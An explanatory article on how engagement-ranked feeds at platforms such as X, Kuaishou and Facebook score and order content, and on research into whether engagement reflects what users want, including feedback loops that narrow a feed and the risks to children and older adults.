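# Engagement Optimisation on Consumer Platforms and Its Effects on Children and Older People

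## How engagement-ranked feeds work

Engagement optimisation means choosing content and product features to increase engagement. Engagement here is recorded user behaviour: how long people watch, what they click, like, share or comment on, and how often they return. Social media, video app and chatbot companies all optimise for it to some degree. Social and video apps do this mainly through a recommender system, the software that selects and orders the items each user sees.

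Older feeds listed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. An engagement-ranked feed orders posts by what the user is predicted to do on seeing them, and includes many from accounts the user does not follow. Researchers, courts and regulators disagree about how much harm such feeds do to children, adolescents and some older adults, and about whether designers or users should be held responsible. Much of that disagreement depends on what the software predicts and who decided how to use those predictions.

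### From upload to screen

Most platforms keep their ranking code private, but X, formerly Twitter, has published large parts of its code since 2023, so outsiders know its "For You" feed unusually well. X carries text as well as video, but engineers at short-video apps describe much the same ranking stages in their papers. Suppose someone uploads a thirty-second guitar lesson.

Before anyone has watched it, software converts the clip into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for what the clip is like. A second network converts each user into a list of the same length, using the user's profile and past engagement. To compare the two, the system multiplies the lists position by position and adds up the results:

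match(u, i) = p_u · q_i

where p_u is the user's list and q_i the clip's. Training adjusts the numbers so that users score highly with the kinds of item they have engaged with before. One position might end up tracking something like practical music teaching, though no engineer put it there. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, call this "two-tower" arrangement the standard design for retrieving items at scale.

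When a viewer opens the app, the system first draws up a shortlist, because running its most elaborate model on every recent post would take too much computation. Part of the list comes from accounts the viewer follows. The rest comes from the embedding comparison, which covers posts from the whole platform. The guitar lesson gets in this way because the viewer has finished several similar clips, despite never having heard of the teacher. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced X's 2025 code backwards from the finished timeline to its sources and put the shortlist at about 1,700 posts. Filters remove duplicates, posts more than 48 hours old and posts the viewer has already seen.

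The system then predicts how the viewer will respond to each shortlisted post. In the notes to its May 2026 code release, X (2026) describes a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, which uses the viewer's engagement history to estimate the probability of each of fifteen actions. These include liking, replying, reposting, sharing, following the author and "dwell", which means staying on the post. Four of the fifteen are signs of displeasure: tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post.

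The system combines these probabilities into one ranking score per post, sorts the posts by score, and then makes some adjustments. According to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), X's August 2026 settings multiply the score of a post from an unfollowed account by 0.75, and lower the scores of further posts by the same author so that no one account fills the feed. *SWIM* (2026) describes a different last step at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, where software builds about 70 alternative sequences from 60 candidate videos and another model picks one.

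When the guitar lesson appears, the viewer watches 25 of its 30 seconds and swipes on. The app logs both actions and immediately adds them to the history the model uses to make its next predictions, so the feed can change even though the model itself has not. The same record later becomes training data for the next version of the model. At Tubi, a free streaming service, engineers retrain the ranking model every day on recent interactions, according to *TubiFM* (2026).

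### The ranking score

The score at the centre of this process is a weighted sum:

S = Σ w_a · P(action a)

P(action a) is the predicted probability that this viewer will take action a on this item. The weight w_a is the number of points the platform assigns to that action, and Σ means the products for all the actions are added together. An action the platform wants to avoid gets a negative weight.

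Take the guitar lesson and a clip of a quarrel in the street, with invented numbers for one viewer.

| Action | Weight | Guitar lesson | Street quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches to the end | 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Likes | 4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Comments | 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Taps "not interested" | −40 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The guitar lesson scores 0.30 + 0.80 + 0.05 − 0.08 = 1.07 and the quarrel scores 0.60 + 0.16 + 0.15 − 0.32 = 0.59, so the lesson goes first. Suppose an engineer then raises the weight on watching to the end from 1 to 3, with the same viewer, clips and forecasts. The lesson rises to 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.05 − 0.08 = 1.67, but the quarrel rises to 1.80 + 0.16 + 0.15 − 0.32 = 1.79 and takes first place. The order flips once the weight passes 2.6. Because the score is a sum, one strong forecast can make up for weak ones, so the quarrel can rank first even though hardly anyone was expected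 to like it.

In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) distinguish predicting how a user will react, which a model can do well or badly, from deciding what each reaction is worth, which is the platform's judgment. This judgment is easy to overlook because companies like to stress how much their systems learn unaided. X, for example, says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from its model, but that does not include the weights it gives to reactions. Engineers at short-video companies also adjust scores by hand. *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a team that raised the scores of videos likely to draw a like near the end, on the theory that a user who likes a video late has enjoyed all of it.

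X has not always disclosed its weights. It published a set in 2023, but Bekavac and Mayer found that all 30 weights in the 2025 code had a default value of zero, so an auditor could tell which kinds of engagement the system predicted but not which it rewarded. In August 2026 X published working values. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* that a like counted 0.5, a repost 1, following the author 4, a reply 5, and sharing a post by copying its link 20. The negative weights were far larger in magnitude. Antipov lists −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post.

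The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of actual likes or reports. X added this correction to the code the next day, after some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so it needs a very large weight to have a noticeable effect on the score. Readers therefore can't tell from the weights alone which action affects the feed most. A probable action with a small weight, such as watching, may add more points than a rare action with a large weight.

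The weights also change over time. Li and Gao note that a reply on X carried a weight of 13.5 in 2023 and 5 in August 2026. The Knight First Amendment Institute observed in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, at the time of the first release, that platforms change their weights frequently. If one user's reading of the code is right, the August figures were out of date by early December 2026. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, that user, Mick, gives weights of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested".

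### Explicit and implicit signals

Engineers sort the behaviour used in these predictions into explicit and implicit signals. An explicit signal is something a user does to express a view, such as liking a video, following its creator or tapping "not interested". An implicit signal is behaviour that the system records and interprets whether or not the user meant anything by it, such as watch time, a pause in scrolling, a second viewing or a quick swipe away.

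Short-video feeds rely heavily on implicit signals, mainly because there are so many more of them than explicit ones. Someone who swipes through two hundred clips in an evening may like four. The lack of a like on the other 196 is ambiguous, since people often enjoy a video without tapping anything, but all two hundred clips have a watch time. *DrEM* (2026), a paper on ranking at a short-video platform, calls follows and comments "sparse" behaviours and viewing "dense".

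The layout of short-video apps also makes users' reactions easier to measure. On a page of thumbnails, a user may not have noticed a video they didn't click. A short-video app shows one clip at a time across the whole screen, so every recommendation gets some reaction, even if it is only a swipe after half a second. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) makes this point about its own data, which come from a field experiment on a Chinese app with over 400 million daily users. That app's ranking score combines weighted predictions of viewing duration, likes and shares.

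Much of this data is accidental. Systems treat pauses and rewatches as preferences even when they are incidental, as Costello, Kavanaugh and colleagues point out in *Understanding Algorithms and Platform Design* (2026), a primer for American judges funded by a trial lawyers' endowment. For example, a video left playing on an unattended phone can register a long watch time. How far engagement reflects what people want is a harder question, and it applies to deliberate signals too.

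During the Netflix Prize, a public contest that ran from 2006 to 2009, researchers mostly tried to predict how users would rate films. Commercial sites focused more on clicks, but ranking by clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails that people opened and then abandoned. YouTube turned to watch time instead. In 2016, three Google engineers, Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, described a system that first picked candidate videos and then ranked them by expected watch time. Today's feeds keep those two stages but predict many actions at once, increasingly using the technology behind chatbots. Bekavac and Mayer report that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors on the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025 that the company was working on merging large language models with the recommender systems of Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

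### The features around the feed

Ranking determines which item a user sees next, while other features affect whether another item appears and whether the user comes back for it. The digital parenting expert Jacqueline Nesi names several of these features in UNICEF's *How social media keeps children’s attention*, and four of them recur in research and lawsuits.

- Infinite scroll is a feed that loads new items as the user moves down, so that it never reaches an end.
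- Autoplay starts the next video without any action by the user.
- Push notifications are messages that an app sends to a phone's screen while the user is doing something else.
- Like counts are running totals, displayed on a post, of how many people have approved of it.

Designers can vary these details. On the Chinese app in the field experiment, a finished video replays until the user swipes, while another app might move on to a new one. It takes evidence about users, not just the presence of such features, to establish whether they make use compulsive. They do add to the data, however, because an endless feed produces more reactions to log.

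### Advertising and the A/B test

Most large social platforms make their money from advertising, and the longer a user stays, the more advertising slots they can sell. Each time a slot comes up in the feed, the platform runs an automatic auction among advertisers. Costello and colleagues explain that the winner depends on the bid and on the predicted chance that this user will respond. Suppose an app shows one advertisement for every two minutes of viewing and earns half a cent from each. A user who stays for an hour brings in 15 cents, and one who stays for 66 minutes brings in 16.5. Longer sessions also give the platform more behavioural data, which improves its predictions of who will respond to which advertisement.

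Even without an order to engineers, the incentive to keep people watching shapes the product through A/B tests, which are randomised experiments on live users. The company randomly assigns a small share of users to a changed version of the app, keeps a comparison group on the existing version, and compares the two groups on a few chosen measures. If the new version does better, it usually replaces the old one.

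The test in *SWIM* is typical. For seven days, engineers at Kuaishou used a new model to choose among the candidate running orders for 5% of traffic. They reported that app stay time, the total time a user spends in the app, rose by 0.351% (95% confidence interval 0.27% to 0.42%). Seven-day retention, a measure of whether users keep coming back over the following week, rose by 0.048%.

These small percentages add up because Kuaishou has more than 400 million daily users, who spend on average more than two hours a day in the app. An extra 0.351% of two hours is about 25 seconds, which no user would notice, but if the effect held for everyone, it would total some 2.8 million hours of viewing a day. Teams run such tests continually, and the gains accumulate. The team that favoured late likes first gained 0.11% in watch time from a better prediction model, then 0.13% from its adjustment to the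 scores, and another 0.10% from a further adjustment for viewers who follow an author and then like the video.

The choice of measure therefore has much the same effect as an explicit instruction. Tubi's primary measure is total viewing time, and after testing its new model, the company adopted it for search results and for ordering rows of titles. An effect that nobody measures cannot count against a change, and a seven-day test will miss any effect that takes months to appear.

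Companies also measure things other than engagement. *NEXT* (2026) reports a several-week test on a short-video platform with about 100 million users, in which a new source of recommendations raised watch time by 0.53%. The engineers also checked "guardrails", measures that a change must not make worse, and found no statistically significant deterioration in negative feedback or safety. They present the gain in watch time under the heading "User Satisfaction and Content Discovery", which assumes that people who watch for longer are more satisfied.

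## What engagement measures and what it misses

A company that keeps a feature because it raised watch time assumes that people spend more time on things they value. Mark Zuckerberg told a Los Angeles jury in February 2026 that he believes "if something is valuable, people will use it more", Sentinel Colorado reported. According to the Daily Journal, he also described time spent as a "proxy" for whether users find the platform valuable. Economists use the term revealed preference for this kind of reasoning, which infers what people want from what they choose.

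A platform that uses engagement to measure value has to assume that whatever gets more use is valuable. This doesn't follow, even if valuable things do get more use. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2018 post in which Zuckerberg described an exception. He wrote that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

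Four things are easy to confuse: what a user does, what she wants at that moment, what she wants on reflection, and what is good for her. Suppose a viewer watches a video of a street quarrel to the end at half past midnight. She wants to know how it ends, but if asked the next morning, she might say she would rather have watched guitar lessons or gone to bed. Whether the late night harmed her is a separate question, which depends on her sleep and the rest of her life.

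Engagement logs record only what a user does, which can differ from what she wants even at that moment. Some people like a video, or watch it for longer than they want to, because they hope to influence what the feed shows. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users and found that 32 had deliberately engaged with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. People can also want to watch something in the moment that they would not want on reflection, such as what Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, calls the "car crash we can't look away from" (quoted in Social Media Today). Even what a person wants after careful thought can be bad for her, as when a teenager with an eating disorder wants diet videos.

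### The divided user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of the gap between what people want in the moment and what they want on reflection. It begins with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably welcome a refill.

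In a simplified model, a user who finishes an item goes on to another with probability p, so the expected length of a session is 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p) items. We can use this model to compare two feeds, where an item's net value is its worth to the user minus what she could have got from doing something else.

| Feed | p | Expected items | Net value per item | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
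| Guitar lessons | 0.5 | 2 | +1 | +2 |
| Street quarrels | 0.9 | 10 | −0.2 | −2 |

A platform that maximises session length will show the user the quarrels because they hold her attention five times as long, even though they leave her worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy but mistakes engagement for happiness, so it can make this choice without being greedy.

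In the full model, two selves share one user. The reflective self gets an average value v̄ from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The impulsive self only reacts to the item just seen. With probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness", it moves on to the next item before the reflective self can decide anything. A session therefore consists of the items the user wanted, 1/(1 − q) on average, followed by a tail of p/(1 − p) items from which she gains nothing and loses W each time. The expected number of items T and the expected net benefit S are:

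E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In this example, v̄ = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, so the user wants two items, and the platform changes only the moreishness.

| Moreishness p | Items watched | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Engagement triples while the user's benefit falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user no better off than if she had never opened the app. If moreishness rises slightly further, she quits "cold turkey". Her sessions keep getting longer until then, so the platform cannot tell from their length that she is about to leave.

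Longer sessions can also mean that the user is benefiting more. If the guitar lessons improve, v̄ and q rise, and the user stays longer and gains more. A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish this from the previous case. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when the most engaging content is not the best for the user, there are two possible reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold her interest for longer while giving her less per item, like a ten-part guitar course where one short clip would have done. If none of the content is very moreish and all of it is roughly equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit.

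### Who can leave

Net benefit never falls below zero in this model because the user's reflective self decides whether to open the app and correctly estimates whether she will be glad she did. She doesn't need to know p or q to do this. Economists call such a user "sophisticated". She would never open the feed of street quarrels in the simplified example, so the platform would get no engagement from her.

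Kleinberg and colleagues assume, without testing it, that users can foresee how a session will go and use that to decide whether to open the app. To do so, a user must remember how earlier sessions went, connect the bad ones with the app, and act on that knowledge. A ten-year-old with a new phone has few sessions to learn from and may put her tiredness down to school. An adult with dementia may forget last night's session and so learn nothing from it. A fifteen-year-old may expect a bad session and open the app anyway because her friends make their plans there. Kleinberg and colleagues also note that videos embedded in other sites reach people who never chose to visit the platform, so even a competent adult can lose the chance to decide.

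If a user lacks foresight, nothing in the model stops the platform from going past the point where her net benefit is zero. If p rises to 0.9 in the example above, she watches 11 items and ends up 5 units worse off than if she had stayed away. She also produces more engagement than any sophisticated user would, so a platform that learns from engagement would rank her above all of them. This result is deduced from the model, and evidence is needed to show how many children or cognitively impaired adults it describes.

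### What Twitter users said they wanted

The model does not establish how far real feeds depart from what people want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap on Twitter in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 American adults who used the site at least a few times a week and had them install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each participant followed, mixed the two sets, and asked about every tweet, including whether the participant wanted to be shown tweets like it.

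Participants rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely answers vary) higher than those in the chronological feed. They rated the political tweets that the algorithm chose 0.18 SD lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD. Readers felt angrier after reading them, but also a little happier.

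In a long-running Twitter experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, users with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day than users with a ranked feed. So ranking had a large effect on how much people used Twitter, but almost none on how much they said they wanted the posts they saw.

The audit's sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and it included no children. A quick "yes", "no" or "indifferent" is only a rough guide to what someone wants on reflection. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by these answers, anger and partisanship fell, but mainly because tweets from the other political side disappeared. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. People can sincerely want a feed that flatters their own side, even though it may not be good for them or anyone else.

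A later study suggests that replies are a poorer guide to users' values than likes and reposts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as caring, tradition and conformity to rules. The posts from accounts they followed broadly matched those values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the algorithm amplified were negatively correlated with the users' own, at −0.15. Likes and reposts fitted people's values fairly well. Replies hardly did, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans, perhaps because people reply to posts that annoy them. Epstein and colleagues point out that the code Twitter released in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The evidence on replies is thin,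 since the study recorded only 961 of the users' own likes, reposts and replies combined, from 149 people. In a replication, the values that the algorithm amplified matched Republicans' own very slightly and still conflicted with Democrats'.

Engagement can also stay the same while people's feelings change. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), a field experiment on X, found that participants who saw fewer hostile partisan posts reported less sadness and about 5 points less anger on the study's scale. Their rates of liking and resharing did not change significantly, so a company that tracked only those two measures would have missed the emotional effects.

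### Facebook's better-sounding metric

In January 2018 Facebook tried to move away from measuring passive viewing. Zuckerberg announced that product teams would aim for "meaningful social interactions" instead of helping people find relevant content. He cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with other people, and said he expected time on Facebook to fall. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported a less public motive from internal documents, which was that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and the company feared people might eventually stop using the site.

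Facebook used a points system to rank posts by meaningful interaction. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment earned 30, with multipliers for how closely the people were connected. Before those multipliers, two long comments from people insulting each other counted for more than fifty likes.

Time on the site fell as expected, and the number of daily users mostly improved. Hagey and Horwitz report that publishers and political parties also adapted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals struggled.

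Outside evidence fits part of this account. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) compared what users saw with a statistical forecast of what they would have seen without the 2018 ranking change. The change removed a large quantity of non-political posts by Pages, the accounts of publishers and organisations, while political posts tended to survive, probably because they provoke discussion. In response to the reporting, Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames the ranking change for those divisions, but it does not address the complaint about what the feed rewarded.

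Evidence on whether the change made users happier is mixed. When Facebook's researchers surveyed users during the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had got worse. But in a test that kept the old ranking for a comparison group, the change raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The test is better evidence of the change's effect. Another comparison, a survey of 100,000 people, found no difference in general well-being, the benefit Zuckerberg had promised.

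Managers also began to treat the new metric, MSI, as a target to protect. In April 2020 staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to travel through long chains of reshares. The boost had helped false content spread. According to a memo, Zuckerberg replied that the company would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". But reducing harmful content did not always lower engagement. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reported that when Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before.

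Facebook had switched from measuring watching to measuring commenting. Comments showed that people were talking to each other, but the points system did not measure whether they were glad of the conversation.

### The case for engagement

Ranking designers have good reasons for relying on engagement. Cunningham and colleagues drew on a workshop of 18 specialists, with seven large platforms represented. Several of the companies had kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and those users spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to keep coming back. When Facebook and Instagram tried such feeds in 2020, time spent fell over three months by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources also increased, by 70% on Facebook, although the ranked feed there had used quality filters as well as engagement predictions.

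Asking people what they want is difficult. Only a small fraction of users see a survey, so a platform has to predict everyone else's answers. One company reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers. People respond differently to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?", and on five-point scales most pick 4 or 5. They may also describe the tastes they would like to have, or say what they think the researcher wants to hear.

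Settings are no more reliable than engagement as a record of what people want. According to an internal Meta document, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to do so, but 35% left them hidden when hiding was the default. The default largely determined these figures, so neither can be taken as the share of people who want like counts hidden.

The best argument for behavioural data concerns retention over months or years. A user is away from the feed when she decides whether to return, and in Kleinberg's model the reflective self makes that decision. Tracking retention has sometimes corrected errors that short tests encouraged. Facebook removed some of its filters against clickbait and other poor content for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time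 fell by 0.5% within three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and grown.

These results make long-term retention a better guide than session length. But the experiments with chronological feeds only show that people prefer a sorted feed to a mostly unsorted one, which is a weak test. People also return out of habit or because their friends are there, and experiments on self-control find that some use social media more than they want to. Retention is least informative about users who cannot foresee a bad session, or who foresee one but cannot act on it, because the argument assumes that people return by considered choice.

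### A contented heavy viewer

A 78-year-old widower, for example, might watch old concert recordings for six hours a day. He lives alone and has few visitors. He enjoys the concerts while they are on, and says the next morning that he is glad he watched them. His behaviour matches what he wants both in the moment and on reflection, so engagement is an accurate measure of what he wants.

In the model, his situation corresponds to a lower W, the value of the alternatives. Suppose he has the same tastes and feed as the user in the earlier example, with p = 0.8, but little else to do, so W is 0.25 instead of 1. He also watches six items per session, but his net benefit is 4.5, while hers was 0. It would be a mistake to treat his long sessions as harmful in themselves, and a company that saw only session lengths could not tell the two users apart.

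Whether watching the concerts is good for him depends partly on what welfare is. If a life goes well when people get what they want on reflection, his being glad of the concerts is strong evidence that they are good for him. If friendship and health are good in themselves, he could be glad and still be missing something. Even then, the concerts harm him only if they displace something better, and without them he might spend the same hours in a silent flat.

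W is fixed in the model, but in life it can change. If he stops answering invitations because watching the concerts is easier, the invitations will stop coming, his alternatives will get worse, and the same feed will look better by comparison. He could then truthfully report that watching is the best part of his day. To find out whether the feed had helped or harmed him, someone would have to know what his days were like before it and what he would be doing without it.

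## How a feed gives a user more of the same

The widower may have come across one concert clip among dozens of others, watched it to the end, and found several more the next evening. This is a feedback loop, in which the feed influences what users do and then uses their behaviour to choose what to show them next. The loop works the same way whether the clips are about concerts, diet tips or grief.

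### One pause on a sad video

Suppose a sixteen-year-old scrolling through a short-video app stops at a clip of a girl talking about her dog's death. She watches to the end but doesn't press like or comment. The app adds the long watch time to her history, so more clips about loss reach her next shortlist and rank higher on it. She now sees three sad clips where she would have seen two, and she may stop at any of them.

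A simplified example shows how far this can go. The app has two topics, sad videos and comedy, and each starts with half the feed. The user's watch rate, meaning the average share of a clip that she watches, is 0.6 for sad videos and 0.5 for comedy, and it never changes. After each round of viewing, the app multiplies each topic's weight by e^(watch rate), where e is about 2.718, and divides the next round's feed in proportion to the weights. After n rounds, the share of sad videos is:

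share = e^(0.6n) / (e^(0.6n) + e^(0.5n)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1n))

After one round, sad videos make up 52.5% of her feed, a change she would hardly notice. After 20 rounds, they make up 88%. If the app had divided the feed in proportion to her watch rates, their share would have levelled off at 55%. The small difference in watch rates has a growing effect because it compounds, like interest on a loan. A difference of only 0.01 would also produce an 88% share after 200 rounds.

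Real recommenders don't keep two weights per user, and many have rules against repetition. But without such rules, a system that sorted strictly by these watch rates would change the feed more abruptly, putting every sad clip above every comedy clip from the first round.

Now suppose that her interest in sad videos grows as she sees more of them. Her watch rate for them rises by 0.04 for every ten percentage points their share of the feed exceeds 50%. Her watch rate for comedy stays at 0.5.

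| Round | Share of sad videos, fixed taste | Share of sad videos, rising interest | Watch rate for sad videos, rising interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 62% | 65% | 0.66 |
| 10 | 73% | 82% | 0.73 |
| 15 | 82% | 94% | 0.78 |
| 20 | 88% | 99% | 0.79 |

The feed is now 88% sad after 12 rounds instead of 20. But someone who knew only that 82% of the user's feed was sad could not tell whether her taste had changed, because the feed reaches 82% in both versions.

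Formal measures of amplification also don't identify its cause. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues, 2025) compares the share of a user's recommendations that carry a content warning with the share of their history that does. If sad videos made up 50% of a user's history and 88% of their recommendations, amplification would be 76% (88 is 76% more than 50), whatever the cause.

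### Three reasons a feed narrows

One possible cause is that the system exploits a fixed taste. The user watches sad videos slightly longer, and the system measures this correctly and keeps acting on it. *WatchLens* (2026), a small experiment with real viewers, gave all participants a home feed drawn at random from five categories but varied how the site chose what to offer after each video. When the site offered similar videos, people spent longer on each one and watched more of them per session. Total watch time per session showed the largest relative increase. This suggests that a company that optimises watch time has a reason to serve similar clips even if users' tastes never change.

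A second cause is that the system learns from data it produced itself. Once sad videos fill 88% of the feed, a hundred clips include 88 sad ones and 12 comedies. If her watch rates stay the same, she watches the equivalent of about 53 full sad clips and 6 full comedies. A system that used only these totals would rate her liking for sad videos about nine times as high as her liking for comedy. A better system would divide by the number of clips shown, but it would still have little evidence about comedy and none about subjects it never shows. If she disliked the only two woodworking clips she saw, the system may never show her a third, even if she would have loved it.

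Kuaishou's engineers describe this problem in their own app. *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on such records overfit "historically reinforced interaction patterns" and can narrow a user's feed to a few interests. To get independent evidence, the app occasionally bypasses the ranking and inserts a video chosen at random from all the candidates at a random place in the feed. Reactions to these videos help train a model that corrects the usual predictions. In a live test, the new system increased both long-term engagement and the diversity of users' interests. This suggests that some of the narrowing came from wrong predictions about what people would watch, and that correcting them was good for business.

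Zhang and colleagues also found that users with more diverse interests were more likely to keep returning. That correlation is weaker evidence than the test, because people who use the app more will tend to have more interests on this measure. Zhang and colleagues counted an interest only once a user had given enough positive feedback in a category.

Engagement can also rise while the range of videos shrinks. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) states that when Kuaishou deployed a new recommender, likes, follows, comments and forwards rose by 9.6% to 29.2%. But views of newly uploaded videos fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in a lighter version, and the recommendations became more densely clustered.

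A system that learns from data its own recommendations generate can form a distorted picture of a user whose tastes haven't changed. In simulations with film ratings, *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) found that users' recorded tastes moved further from their starting point with each round, although the simulations held their actual tastes fixed. Women's recorded tastes moved towards those of the whole population.

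The third cause is preference shift, where the system changes what the user wants. In the table, this is the rise in her watch rate from 0.60 to 0.79. Someone worried about manipulation will care about this cause most, but it is the hardest to observe because a company records what users watch, not what they would have wanted under a different feed.

### When the loop runs away

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) gives an early mathematical account of preference shift. It defines a loop as degenerate if the user's interests eventually move without limit from where they began. The degeneracy is weak if the interests pass any given limit but may come back, and strong if they don't come back.

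Roughly speaking, weak degeneracy requires only that the system keeps showing an item and that each showing keeps moving the user's interest by an amount that doesn't shrink towards zero. The user's interest will then eventually pass any limit, even if its movements have no overall direction. Strong degeneracy requires the movement to reinforce itself, so that high interest tends to rise with each showing and low interest tends to fall. The sixteen-year-old's loop is not degenerate in either sense, because her watch rate levels off just below 0.8, but her feed still becomes almost entirely sad.

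Jiang and colleagues found that a more accurate recommender makes a user's interests drift faster, because it is better at finding what the user already leans towards. Showing items whose appeal is uncertain slows the drift, as does a growing supply of new items. These results come from theory and simulation, and real users' tastes were not measured.

In that model, a reaction to one item gives no information about similar items. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) studies a more realistic system, which matches lists of numbers for users and items, as described earlier. The paper assumes that a user likes a well-matched item slightly more than the system predicts, and a badly matched one slightly less. The size of the difference depends on the user's "sensitivity", a number between 0 and 1.

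With a sensitivity of 0.5, Kalimeris and colleagues' formulas give a predicted chance of 62% that the user will like a moderately well-matched video, when the true chance is 79%. Because the estimate was too low, the system raises it, but by the time it predicts 73%, the true chance has risen to 85%. Each correction leads to more drift, so the prediction never catches up. They prove that if the items vary enough, the process has only one resting point, a user with no preferences at all, and that anyone who starts with even a slight preference moves away from it.

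Kalimeris and colleagues found in simulations that the most sensitive users drifted fastest. They conclude that how far the effects appear "is ultimately up to the user", but this wording is odd because sensitivity in the model is a fixed trait that the user does not choose. The model also assumes that people drift towards what they see, so the proof shows only what happens if they do.

Another simulation helps explain how a user might reach material that is very rare on a platform. Kalimeris and colleagues made 1% of the items "problematic" and simulated users whose tastes leaned towards them. The system first recommended ordinary items that resembled the problematic ones, which acted as a "bridge". The probability that the system would recommend problematic items kept growing even when they made up only 0.1% of the total.

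Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook. They identified users whose recommended videos had averaged more than 25% borderline nudity over a week. For about 37,000 of them, Facebook multiplied the ranking scores of such videos by 0.1, while a similar group kept the usual ranking. Over three weeks, users in the first group saw progressively less of this content than those in the second, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The usual ranking had therefore shown these users more borderline content than was best even for engagement. The experiment doesn't show that their tastes had drifted, because the same result would occur if their tastes were fixed and the system had estimated them wrongly.

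*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates users who can refuse a recommendation as their opinions change, and looks for policies that limit how far those opinions drift. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulates online shops that regularly retrain their recommenders. In the simulation, individual customers bought a wider variety of products, but demand became concentrated on a few popular items, and with some recommenders customers' purchases grew more alike.

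What a company can do about harmful content also depends on whether users' tastes change. In the model from *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024), recommending the items with the highest predicted engagement also minimises harm if tastes are fixed. This no longer holds if tastes shift towards what people see, and a penalty on harmful items may then have no effect unless the system accounts for the shift.

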